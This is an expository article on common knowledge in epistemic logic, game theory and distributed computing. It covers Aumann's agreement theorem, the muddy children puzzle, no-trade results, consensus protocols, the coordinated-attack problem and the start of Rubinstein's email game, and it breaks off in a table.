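# Common knowledge, withheld information and the spread of error in networks of agents

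## What makes knowledge common

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers developed the idea in the late 1960s to explain conventions such as stopping at a red light. Economists later used it to study bets and trades between people who know different things, and computer scientists used it to study machines that can coordinate only by sending messages. In all three fields, an agent is anyone or anything that holds information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm, a computer process or an AI system. The theory has since helped explain why agents withhold what they know and how mistakes spread from one agent to another.

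Everyone in a group can know a fact without its being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she is the only one who knows. The lateness is mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it but need not know that the others do. Then one student says aloud that the instructor has told him he will be late again. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student learns that the others know, that the others know that she knows, and so on. A student who wants company for a coffee can now just get up and look round, without having to explain why there is time. The remark is a public announcement, a statement that everyone hears and sees everyone else hear.

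### States, cells and levels

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave the idea the mathematical form that most later work uses. It starts from a set of possible states of the world. Each state is a full description of everything relevant, and exactly one is true. An agent's information partition divides the states into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same cell. If the true state is ω, agent *i* learns only that the true state is in *P*ᵢ(ω), the cell containing ω.

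An event is the set of all states in which some statement holds. Agent *i* knows the event *F* at ω if *P*ᵢ(ω) ⊆ *F*, that is, if *F* holds in every state the agent cannot rule out. Since the true state always lies in the agent's cell, no agent in this model can know something false.

A die rolled behind a screen illustrates the model. Ann learns whether the roll is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and Ben learns whether it is 1, 2–3, 4 or 5–6. Each knows how the other gets information.

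- Ann's partition: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}
- Ben's partition: {1}, {2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6}

Suppose the roll is 1, and take the event "three or less". Ann's cell is {1, 2} and Ben's is {1}, so both know that the roll is three or less. Ann also knows that Ben knows it, because even if the roll were 2, his cell would be {2, 3}. But she does not know that Ben knows that she knows it. For all Ann knows, the roll is 2, in which case Ben could not rule out 3. If the roll were 3, Ann's cell would be {3, 4}, and she would not know that the roll is three or less.

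Write *EF* for the set of states in which everyone knows *F*, *E*²*F* for those in which everyone knows that everyone knows *F*, and so on. Common knowledge of *F* is then the whole endless list at once:

*CF* = *EF* ∩ *E*²*F* ∩ *E*³*F* ∩ …

| Level | Rolls at which it holds for "three or less" | Rolls at which it holds for "four or less" |
|---|---|---|
| *E*: everyone knows | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
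| *E*²: everyone knows that everyone knows | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| *E*³: one level more | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

"Four or less" has stopped shrinking. Whenever it is true, everyone knows it, so it passes every later level without further checking.

Aumann's definition replaces the endless list with a single test. The test starts with the true state and adds every state that shares a cell with it in anyone's partition, then every state that shares a cell with one of those, and so on until there are no more to add. From a roll of 1, Ann's cell {1, 2} adds 2, Ben's cell {2, 3} adds 3, Ann's cell {3, 4} adds 4, and the process stops. Doing this from every state gives the finest common coarsening of the two partitions, which is the most detailed partition that doesn't split any cell of either agent's partition. Here it is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6}. An event is common knowledge if it contains the cell of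 this partition that includes the true state.

The test and the list agree because each "knows that" is one step of the walk. "Ann knows *F*" means that *F* contains her cell. "Ann knows that Ben knows *F*" means that *F* contains every cell of Ben's that overlaps hers. The sentences in the list are all true exactly when *F* contains every cell that a chain of overlapping cells can reach. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) describes the walk as zigzagging between the two partitions.

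Pooled information is what someone would know who had all the evidence that the agents hold separately. It comes from intersecting the agents' cells, whereas common knowledge comes from joining cells together. If the roll is 3, Ann has {3, 4} and Ben has {2, 3}. Neither knows the number, but together they have enough information to work it out, since 3 is the only state in both cells. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this distributed knowledge and put it at the bottom of a hierarchy. Above it comes a fact that at least one member knows, then mutual knowledge, then the higher levels *E*², *E*³ and so on, with common knowledge at the top. On their account, most communication moves facts up this hierarchy. They distinguish fact discovery, in which someone comes to know a fact that was previously only distributed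 knowledge, from fact publication, in which a fact becomes common knowledge.

The assumption that Ann and Ben know each other's partitions, and that this is itself common knowledge, looks suspicious. Aumann replied that it doesn't restrict the model, because a full description of a state includes how each agent gets information in it. If Ann is unsure what Ben can see, the model needs more states, one for each thing he might be able to see, and these extra states matter for secrets.

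### The muddy children

The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a puzzle of this kind in 1953 and remarked, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it was already well known. In the version that Halpern and Moses use, children have been playing outside and some have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Suppose there are three children, and Alice and Bob are muddy but Carol is clean. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks repeatedly whether any of them can tell if her own forehead is muddy. The children answer simultaneously, they are truthful, they reason perfectly, and all of this is common knowledge.

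The first time he asks, all three say no. The second time, Alice and Bob say yes. All three could already see mud before he spoke, so what did they learn from him?

Three digits represent each state, one each for Alice, Bob and Carol in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. The true state is 110. Before the father speaks, Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean, so her cell is {010, 110}. Bob's is {100, 110} and Carol's is {110, 111}. None of these cells contains 000, so "at least one is muddy" is mutual knowledge. But Alice does not know that Bob knows it. As far as she can tell, the state may be 010, in which case Bob would see two clean foreheads and could not rule out 000.

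Course notes from Duke University place the eight states at the corners of a cube. Each edge represents one child's uncertainty about her own forehead, and each of the three children has the edges that run in one direction. Walking from 110 to 000 takes two edges, one of Alice's and one of Bob's. With *k* muddy children, the walk to 000 takes *k* edges, which is why Halpern and Moses find that, before the father speaks, everyone's knowledge of the mud holds up to level *k* − 1 but fails at level *k*. A path of edges connects every corner to every other, so at the start nothing about the mud is common knowledge.

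The announcement cuts off the corner 000.

| Moment | States still open in public | Alice's cell | Bob's cell | Carol's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | all eight | {010, 110} | {100, 110} | {110, 111} |
| After the announcement | all except 000 | {010, 110} | {100, 110} | {110, 111} |
| After the first round of "no" | 110, 101, 011, 111 | {110} | {110} | {110, 111} |
| After the second round of answers | 110 | {110} | {110} | {110} |

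The second row has the same cells as the first, so no child learns anything about any forehead from the father. The difference is that in 010, which is not the actual state, Bob would now know that he is the muddy child. Alice cannot rule out 010, so what Bob would do there matters to her.

Nobody says yes to the first question. Alice would have said yes in state 100, Bob in 010 and Carol in 001, so those three states are ruled out. Because everyone hears everyone say no, it is now common knowledge that at least two children are muddy. Alice and Bob each see only one muddy forehead, so they each know that they are muddy. Carol sees two and is still unsure. When Alice and Bob say yes to the second question, Carol learns that she is clean, because if she were muddy, they would each have seen two muddy foreheads and been unsure too.

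If the father asks his questions without making the announcement first, no child in any of the eight states can work out from what she sees whether her own forehead is muddy, so every child says no. Because the answers are the same in every state, they rule nothing out, however often he asks. Halpern and Moses prove this for any number of children. With the announcement, *k* muddy children find out that they are muddy at the *k*-th question. Aaronson's version has a hundred children, all muddy, who stay seated for 99 questions and stand up together at the hundredth.

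Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that *k* muddy children need only level *k*, but the father's announcement gives them every level at once. For other tasks no finite level is enough, and in the 1980s computer scientists asked whether agents with unreliable messengers could ever reach common knowledge.

### Why telling each child privately fails

Suppose the father takes each child aside, without the others noticing, and says that at least one of the children is muddy. Every child has then heard the same sentence that let the muddy children work out that they were muddy when he said it publicly. Halpern and Moses say that telling them privately would be "of no help at all".

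The partition model shows where the reasoning fails once the states also record whom the father has spoken to. Alice knows that he has spoken to her but not whether he has spoken to Bob or to Carol, so her cell now has eight states instead of two. In some of them she is clean and Bob has heard nothing, so Bob sees no mud, has no reason to think there is any, and says no. When Bob actually says no to the first question, Alice therefore cannot tell whether he sees mud on her or has not been told anything. She cannot conclude that she is muddy, at this question or at any later one.

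The father could go round again, still in secret, and tell each child that he has told all the others. Alice would then know that Bob knows, and for two muddy children that extra level is enough. For three it is not, because Alice would also have to know that Bob knows that Carol knows, and she doesn't know whether Bob got the second message. Each secret round adds only one level, so no finite number of rounds can produce the endless list of levels that a single announcement in front of everyone creates.

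Knowledge can also become common without an announcement. In his book *Meaning* (1972), the philosopher Stephen Schiffer described two people dining with a conspicuous candle on the table between them. Each faces both the candle and the other person, so without either of them mentioning the candle, each knows it is there, knows that the other knows, and so on.

Two accounts from 1969 preceded Schiffer's. The sociologist Friedell, in *On the structure of shared awareness*, built an algebra for sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks …" and used it to define "common opinion". The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention*, started from the public occasion rather than from the list. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes Lewis's definition: a fact is common knowledge in a population if some state of affairs meets three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe that the state of affairs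 holds; it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this; and it indicates the fact to everyone. The remark made aloud in the classroom is such a state of affairs. If people also have reason to believe that they share standards of inference and background information, the whole list follows from these conditions.

Lewis's version of common knowledge is about reasons to believe, and a person can have a reason to believe something without ever drawing the conclusion. This answers the common complaint that no one can hold infinitely many thoughts about thoughts. Aaronson puts the limit of reliable human reasoning at three or four levels. The children in the puzzle do have to draw their conclusions, and a hundred real children would surely fail to do so.

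Vromen reports that Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because a belief that meets his conditions need not be knowledge and may even be false. If the student who spoke up had misheard the instructor, the whole class would share a false belief, and each member would have reason to think that the others held it too.

### Degrees of belief

A model in which nobody can know anything false needs an addition before it can deal with error, and the addition is probability. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking in its evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. In the partition model the evidence is a cell, and the posterior probability of an event *A* is the share of the cell's prior probability that falls inside *A*: *p*(*A* ∩ *P*ᵢ) / *p*(*P*ᵢ). Bayes' rule is the same operation written for a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *D*:

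*p*(*H* | *D*) = *p*(*D* | *H*) × *p*(*H*) / *p*(*D*)

A hypothesis gains to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than the agent expected it to be.

Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. The prior is uniform over its chance of landing heads, θ, from 0 to 1, so the prior probability of heads is 1/2. One agent sees a toss land heads. By Bayes' rule, the weight on each value of θ changes from 1 to θ ÷ 1/2, or 2θ. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of θ under the new weights, ∫₀¹ θ · 2θ *d*θ = 2/3. A second agent with the same prior sees a different toss land tails and arrives at 1/3. An agent who saw both tosses would arrive at 1/2.

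Suppose the coin is fair. Both agents' estimates are then off by a sixth, in opposite directions, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning and their combined evidence would give the right answer. The agents share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. Aumann's theorem of 1976 shows that such agents cannot continue to differ once their posteriors are common knowledge.

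The work of the following fifty years addresses two questions. The first is what makes information spread and become common, so that the agent who saw heads learns about the tails. The second is what happens to errors as information spreads. For example, a third agent may hear "two-thirds" from the first and repeat it, and a fourth who hears it from both may count one coin toss as two.

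## From 1976: why agents with the same prior cannot agree to disagree

Suppose the agent who saw heads and the agent who saw tails tell each other their probabilities for heads on the next toss, 2/3 and 1/3, and each trusts the other. Aumann's theorem implies that they cannot both keep these probabilities. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

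Aumann published this "with some diffidence" because the mathematics was trivial once he had defined common knowledge. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that as students in the summer of 1977 they could neither believe the paper nor figure it out, and that their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, couldn't either.

### The proof

Let *M* be the smallest event that is common knowledge at the true state. *M* is the cell containing the true state in the finest common coarsening of the two partitions, so it is a union of cells of agent 1's partition and also a union of cells of agent 2's.

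Agent 1's posterior for the event *A* is common knowledge, so it is the same number, *q*₁, in every state of *M*. In each of agent 1's cells inside *M*, then, *A* takes up a share *q*₁ of the cell's prior probability. If *A* takes up the same share of every piece, it takes up that share of the whole:

*p*(*A* ∩ *M*) = *q*₁ × *p*(*M*)

*M* is also a union of agent 2's cells, so the same reasoning gives *p*(*A* ∩ *M*) = *q*₂ × *p*(*M*). Both posteriors therefore equal *p*(*A* ∩ *M*) / *p*(*M*), the probability of *A* given *M*. This last step needs the common prior, because two agents with different priors could get different values for this ratio.

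Mutual knowledge of the posteriors does not guarantee that they are equal. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Agent 1 has the cells {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, agent 2 has {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*}, the event is {*a*, *d*}, and the true state is *a*. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3, and each knows the other's posterior. But agent 2 cannot rule out *c*, where agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The proof does not apply because agent 2's posterior is not constant across the four states. Its average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which equals agent 1's posterior.

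### How conversation leads to agreement

The theorem describes agents whose posteriors are already common knowledge, and Aumann only sketched how they might become so. When each agent is known to have seen a single toss, one exchange is enough. An agent who announces 2/3 must have seen heads and one who announces 1/3 must have seen tails, so both move to 1/2. But if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, a listener can't tell how much evidence lies behind the number, because three heads in four tosses also give a posterior of 2/3. She may then give more weight to her own tosses. Aumann expected the agents to keep revising and announcing their posteriors until they were equal.

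*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved this for two agents with finite partitions. The agents take turns announcing their posteriors. After each announcement, the listener removes from her cell every state in which the speaker would have announced a different posterior. Both agents can also work out which states the listener would have removed if any other state had been the true one.

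In this example, there are nine equally likely states, and the event is {3, 4}. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Agent 2's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1, and agent 1 speaks first.

| Turn | What the speaker would announce in each cell still open | Announcement | States it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {1, 2, 3}: 1/3; {4, 5, 6}: 1/3; {7, 8, 9}: 0 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 |
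| Agent 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4}: 1/2; {5, 6}: 0 | 1/2 | 5, 6 |
| Agent 1 | {1, 2, 3}: 1/3; {4}: 1 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | {1, 2, 3}: 1/3 | 1/3 | none |

Neither of the first two announcements surprises the listener. In all four states that agent 2 considers possible, agent 1 would start by saying 1/3, and in all three that agent 1 considers possible, agent 2 would answer 1/2. The announcements matter for the same reason as the father's remark to the muddy children. Agent 2 cannot rule out state 4, where agent 1 would have learned from hearing 1/2 and raised its probability to 1. When agent 1 repeats 1/3, agent 2 can rule out state 4 and lowers its own probability to 1/3.

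Such a conversation must end because there are only finitely many states to rule out. Once neither agent could learn anything from the other's next announcement, whichever remaining state is the true one, each agent's posterior is the same throughout the commonly known event, and Aumann's proof applies.

For any number *n*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which one agent repeats one probability and the other repeats a different one for *n* rounds, and then they suddenly agree. In their 2023 paper, they prove that a rational conversation could open with almost any finite list of alternating opinions, such as 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. The only exceptions are lists in which one agent announces a probability of 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree. In the 2000s, researchers began studying how many messages agents need to reach agreement.

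### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

In the nine-state example, the agents end up with the posterior that their pooled information supports, since the overlap of their cells is {1, 2, 3}. This does not always happen. Suppose each of two agents privately tosses a fair coin, and the event is that the coins match. Whatever an agent sees, the other coin matches it with probability 1/2. Both agents therefore say 1/2 in every state, so their announcements rule nothing out, however often they repeat them. If one of them said "mine was heads", the other would know whether the coins matched.

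Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that a prior chosen at random almost never produces such a case. With almost any prior, different evidence leads to different posteriors, so an agent who announces its posterior also reveals its evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with slightly loaded dice, and the same is true of coins. If each coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, an agent who saw heads says 0.51 and one who saw tails says 0.49, so the listener knows how both coins landed.

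This depends on agents announcing exact numbers. If the coins land heads 50.01 per cent of the time, agents who round to the nearest per cent will again say 50 for ever. An agent who announces only a choice, such as "buy" or "don't buy", reveals much less than one who announces a probability, so cases that are rare under the theorem may not be rare in practice.

The review also gives an example of agents who agree from the start and still learn from each other. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time. It is tossed twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each believes with probability 0.9 that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin moves to about 0.94. The right answer is about 0.99 if she saw the other toss, because there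 are then two heads, and 0.9 if she saw the same one. His 0.94 allows for both possibilities. An agent who ignored the possibility that they saw the same toss could count it twice.

### Why speculators should refuse to bet

If agents with the same prior cannot agree to disagree, it is hard to see how they could bet against each other. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) applied this idea to markets in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They imagined a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season, and asked whether she should speculate on it.

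Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem starts with traders who are risk-averse or indifferent to risk and who have already made every mutually beneficial deal. Each then receives private information, such as a report on the harvest. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone likes it at least as much as no trade, then nobody gains from it, and traders who are strictly risk-averse do not trade at all. The theorem does not require a full common prior. The traders can disagree about how likely a good harvest is, because they have already made whatever deals that disagreement allows. But they must agree on how likely each report is if the harvest is good and how likely it is if the harvest is bad. Morris, in *Trade and Information*, describes this condition as an agreed interpretation of signals.

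The proof averages over cells, as Aumann's does. Suppose it were common knowledge that nobody expected to lose from a trade and that one trader expected to gain. Averaged over the commonly known event, the trade would still benefit that trader and harm nobody. The traders could therefore have agreed, before anyone had any information, to make the trade if that event occurred. This contradicts the assumption that they had already made every mutually beneficial deal.

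Milgrom and Stokey also work through a bet between two agents who don't mind risk. Agent 2 pays agent 1 a dollar if outcome 1 happens, and agent 1 pays agent 2 a dollar if outcome 2 happens. Before betting, each learns something about a signal that can take five values.

| Signal | Probability of this signal with outcome 1 | Probability of this signal with outcome 2 | Agent 1's cell | Agent 2's cell |
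|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | {1, 2} | {1} |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | {2, 3} |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | {4, 5} |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | {5} | {4, 5} |

The signal is 3. Agent 1 knows that it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of winning at 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Agent 2 knows that it is 2 or 3 and also gets 2/3. They bet if they are naive, and also if each goes only one step further and asks when the other would accept. Agent 1 finds that agent 2 would like the bet at both signals 3 and 4, so agent 1 seems to learn nothing from agent 2's acceptance.

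When it is common knowledge that both agents are rational, each can work out when the other would refuse the bet. At signal 1, agent 2 knows that outcome 1 has a probability of 0.8 and refuses. So if agent 1 knows that the signal is 1 or 2 and agent 2 accepts, the signal must be 2, where agent 1 wins only one time in four. Agent 1 therefore refuses at both signals. The same reasoning from the other end makes agent 2 refuse at 4 and 5. If agent 1 knows that the signal is 3 or 4, the bet will go ahead only if it is 3, where the odds are even, so an agent even slightly averse to risk would decline. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who would not join a club that would have him as a member.

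Prices in this model still respond to information. They move to the point where nobody wants to trade, and each trader can learn so much from the change in prices that he can ignore his own report. Milgrom and Stokey found this disturbing, because it is unclear why traders would pay for information they cannot profit from, or how the information gets into prices if the people who have it don't trade on it. They left both questions to models of how prices form. A blog post, *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), objects that the theorem assumes the problem away by taking for granted that every trader can calculate the equilibrium price.

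In practice, people trade constantly. White and Haghani (2025) report in *Can Rational People Truly Disagree?* that the enormous volume of trading was one of the puzzles they discussed with Aumann. Some trades have ordinary motives that the theorem sets aside, such as a farmer's wish to insure a crop or an investor's need for cash. Dropping the assumption of risk aversion doesn't explain the rest, because the economists Kreps and Tirole extended no-trade results to traders who are indifferent to risk, according to *Learning and Belief Based Trade*. That leaves traders who interpret the same report differently and traders who, like the naive agents in the example, don't consider what the other side's willingness to trade implies.

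### Consensus through private messages

A conversation between two people is public to both of them, but in a larger group most messages are private, and an agent may never hear directly from most of the others. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki asked in 1990 whether such a group would still end up agreeing. In their model, a protocol fixed beforehand determines who sends a message to whom at each step. Each message is the value that a function *f*, such as a posterior probability, gives to the sender's current cell. According to Houy and Ménager's *Communication, consensus and order. Who wants to speak first?*, the agents eventually reach a consensus if the protocol is fair and *f* is convex.

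A protocol is fair if everyone's messages keep reaching everyone else, either directly or through other agents. A function is convex if its value for the union of two disjoint sets is a weighted average of its values for each, with positive weights on both. Posteriors are convex because the probability of an event given the union of two cells is the average of its probabilities given each cell, weighted by the cells' prior probabilities.

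A ring of three agents shows why these conditions work. Ann writes only to Ben, Ben only to Carol and Carol only to Ann, until nobody can learn anything more from a message. Suppose the highest posterior that Ann holds in any state is 0.8. Ben can tell when she sends 0.8, so the states in which she sends it make up whole cells of his partition. The event has a probability of 0.8 across those states, so Ben's posteriors there average 0.8, and at least one of them is 0.8 or more. By the same argument, Carol's highest posterior is at least as high as Ben's, and Ann's is at least as high as Carol's. Since Ann never goes above 0.8, nobody else does either. Ben's posteriors in those states average 0.8 and none is higher, so they are all exactly 0.8. Carol's are too. Repeating the argument on the remaining states with the next highest posterior shows that the three agree everywhere.

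If Carol stops writing to Ann, the argument fails. Ann never learns what Ben and Carol know, however much she tells them.

Some messages, such as a recommendation to operate on a patient, cannot be averaged, but may still satisfy a weaker property called union consistency: if *f* has the same value for each of two disjoint sets, it has that value for their union. This is enough for two agents who talk to each other to reach consensus, but Ménager, in *Consensus, communication and knowledge*, reports that Parikh and Krasucki found it insufficient for some protocols. Krasucki proved in 1996 that it is sufficient if the protocol contains no cycles. Crescenzi (2022), in *Learning to agree over large state spaces*, generalises Krasucki's conditions to models of any size and requires that everyone can reach everyone else and that anyone who receives a message replies to its sender. Replies help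 because two agents who keep answering each other end up in the situation Aumann's theorem describes, and agreement then spreads from pair to pair. Ménager herself shows that agents who announce the action with the highest expected utility reach consensus under any fair protocol.

What the agents can say affects how long this takes. If their messages are restricted, truthful agents can take forever to share what they could have shared at once. In an example of Crescenzi's, the true state is 4. Ann and Bob each know that it is 3 or 4, and Carol knows that it is a multiple of 4. If all three announced this publicly, they would immediately know the state. Instead they exchange messages through Bob and can say only "I know that it is *k*" or "I don't know". All of them say "I don't know" infinitely many times, and then infinitely many times again, before Carol can work out that the state is 4.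 Crescenzi says that practicality is not the aim.

*Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus* shows that agents following a fair protocol can reach a consensus through private messages without those messages becoming common knowledge. The messages do become common knowledge if each agent passes on, along with her own message, the latest message she knows of from everyone else. *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Noisy Communication* shows that if the messages are noisy as well as private, nothing new can become common knowledge, although the agents may still reach a consensus.

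### Which assumption fails when people disagree

People who respect each other often hear each other out and still disagree. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false of them, and the common prior is the most obvious candidate. Aumann took it from John Harsanyi, who argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that such lasting disagreement might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, but he did not think it conclusive, because each person might suspect the other of a systematic bias in processing evidence.

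Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality alone does not require people to start from the same prior. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that there was usually never a time before the evidence when people held a prior. They have beliefs now, some of them about each other's beliefs, and the modeller adds the prior, so it is unclear what it means to say that they once agreed. Aumann published a reply in the same year, and work by Dov Samet (1998) and Yossi Feinberg (2000) shows that the assumption does have consequences for people's present beliefs. A common prior exists exactly when there is no bet, such as a speculative trade, for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to profit.

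The agents' priors also do not have to be identical. Ziv Hellman proved in 2013 that if priors are close, in a precise sense, then posteriors that are common knowledge are close too.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2001) that typical disagreements are dishonest by people's own standards. They accept that people's priors may differ, but think the typical difference is that each person assumes he reasons better than others, which people disapprove of when someone else does it. A 2006 post on the blog Times and Seasons quotes the resulting advice, which is to look for signs of self-deception and to be warier of your own judgment when others disagree with it. Aumann's point about bias only partly answers Cowen and Hanson, because if two people each explain their disagreement by the other's bias, each still needs a reason to think the bias isn't his own.

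A better reply is that people may be honest but unable to do the inference that the theorem requires. As the LessWrong review points out, a listener has to work out what the speaker must have seen to hold the stated belief, and someone who hears "70 per cent" often cannot do this. For such people it makes more sense to share observations and arguments than probabilities. The 2023 theorem of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis shows that almost any transcript could come from two rational agents, given some set of states and some prior, so outside observers can rarely tell from a transcript alone that the agents were irrational. But the theorem gives no reason to think that an actual quarrel arose that way.

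Other critics question the model of knowledge. In a partition model, an agent who doesn't know something always knows that she doesn't know it. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, considers this the most demanding of the standard axioms. It fails for someone who would notice a dog barking in the night but draws no conclusion when it doesn't bark. Samet proved in 1990 that agents cannot agree to disagree even if this axiom is dropped. As the forum post *Contra Common Knowledge* notes, the result still requires two other assumptions: whatever an agent knows is true, and she knows that she knows it. Geanakoplos went further in 1989 and claimed to have found exactly which errors agents can make in processing information and still be unable to agree to disagree. Harvey Lederman, in his Oxford thesis *Uncommon Knowledge*, shows that this agreement theorem is false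 as stated and corrects it.

Lederman's main criticism, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), is that the proof of Aumann's own theorem needs more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that they update it by Bayes' rule, that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. These requirements are easy to miss in the usual models, because whatever holds in every state of a model is automatically common knowledge in it. Lederman instead imposes Aumann's informal assumptions only in the actual state, and constructs cases in which they all hold and the agents still agree to disagree.

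The two agents with the coin show how this could happen. They have the same prior, but the agent who saw heads may not be sure of this when she hears "one-third". If she knew it, she would infer that the other agent saw tails, and she would move to 1/2. If, for all she knows, he started at one-third and has seen nothing, she has less reason to move. He may have the same doubt about her.

A defender of the theorem could answer by putting the uncertainty into the states, as Aumann did when he assumed that the partitions are common knowledge. The other agent would then be a pessimist in some states and not in others. If both agents' beliefs about this larger set of states come from one prior, the theorem applies again. But then they must have started with the same probability that one of them is a pessimist, which is a stronger assumption than starting with the same view of the coin.

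## The 1980s: whether unreliable messages can create common knowledge

In the conversations described so far, every message arrives. Computers working together over a network cannot count on that, and in the 1970s computer scientists illustrated the problem with a story about two generals. Ann and Ben have camped on opposite sides of a valley, with the enemy between them. They win if both attack at dawn, but if only one attacks, that general's army loses. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp at night, and the enemy may catch him.

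Suppose Ann sends the message "attack at dawn" and Ben receives it. Ann doesn't know that he has, so she won't attack unless he confirms it. Ben sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it arrived, so he can't count on Ann to attack. If she confirms his confirmation, she doesn't know whether he received her second message.

### Why no number of messengers is enough

Suppose the generals agree beforehand on rules for what each will send and whether each will attack, based on the messages that general has received so far. Under these rules, neither general ever attacks alone, and neither attacks if no message gets through. Halpern and Moses showed that under any such rules the generals never attack. They proved this by induction on the number of messages that get through.

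By assumption, nobody attacks if no message gets through. Now suppose that nobody attacks on any night when exactly *k* messages get through, and consider a night when *k* + 1 do. Say the last of these goes from Ann to Ben. Compare this with a night that is the same up to that point, except that the enemy catches this messenger and all later ones. Ann receives the same messages on both nights, so she must make the same decision. Only *k* messages get through on the second night, so she doesn't attack on either night. Ben doesn't attack on the first night either, because the rules never allow him to attack alone.

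This is a result about common knowledge because neither general may ever attack alone. Under this rule, a general who attacks knows that both are attacking. So whenever both are attacking, both know it, which makes it common knowledge, like "four or less" in the example of the die. Generals who insist on certainty therefore need common knowledge, which they cannot get from messengers who may not arrive.

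### Why common knowledge has to arrive all at once

Halpern and Moses also found that when the delivery time is uncertain, messages can fail to create common knowledge even if they always arrive. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so everyone must start to know this at exactly the same moment.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, illustrate the problem with a message from Ann to Ben that takes either one or two seconds to arrive. Ben doesn't know when Ann sent it. After two seconds, Ann knows that he has it. But it may have only just reached him, and for all he knows it took one second and Ann can't yet be sure it has arrived. So Ann doesn't know that Ben knows that she knows he has it. A second later she does, but she doesn't yet know that he knows that, and so on. Each further step takes another second, and there are infinitely many steps,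 so they never complete them all.

Their proof compares two possible histories. In the fast one, both clocks are right and the message takes one second. In the slow one, Ben's clock is a second slow and the message takes two seconds. Ann cannot tell these histories apart, and for Ben the only difference is that everything happens a second later in the slow one. Suppose that in the fast history the content became common knowledge exactly ten seconds after Ann sent it. At ten seconds in both histories, Ann would then know that it was common knowledge. But Ben's situation at ten seconds in the slow history is the same as his situation at nine seconds in the fast one, when the content was not yet common knowledge, so he doesn't know that it is. This is a contradiction, because either both of them know that the content is common knowledge or neither does.

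Replies don't help. A round trip takes three seconds whether Ann's messages take one second and Ben's take two, or the reverse, so the two can exchange messages for ever without finding out which is the case. They could avoid the problem if they learned the delay in one direction, or if they had perfectly synchronised clocks and timestamped their messages.

Taken literally, the result means nothing people say in a video meeting becomes common knowledge, because the sound reaches each person after a slightly different delay. Even a handshake doesn't make a deal common knowledge, since the two people's nervous systems register it at slightly different times. The father's remark to the muddy children made a fact common knowledge only because the puzzle assumes they all heard it at the same instant.

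### The electronic mail game

The generals in the proof refuse to take any risk of attacking alone. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which even players willing to take risks cannot use their confirmations.

In this version of his game, Ann and Ben each choose between a safe action and a risky one. Conditions are bad with probability 0.6 and good with probability 0.4. Each player gets 10 if both play safe in bad conditions or both take the risk in good conditions. Anyone who takes the risk alone loses 20, whatever the conditions, and all other payoffs are 0.

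Only Ann learns the conditions. If they are good, her computer sends a message to Ben's, which automatically confirms it. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the exchange stops at the first failure, which on average comes with the tenth message. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and received, and then chooses.

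In bad conditions Ann plays safe, because taking the risk can never give her a higher payoff. The table starts from this result. Each row then uses the previous row's result and assumes that the other player takes the risk in the more favourable of the two cases.

| What the player has seen | What may have happened | Expected payoff from the risky action, at best | Expected payoff from the safe action |
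|---|---|---|---|
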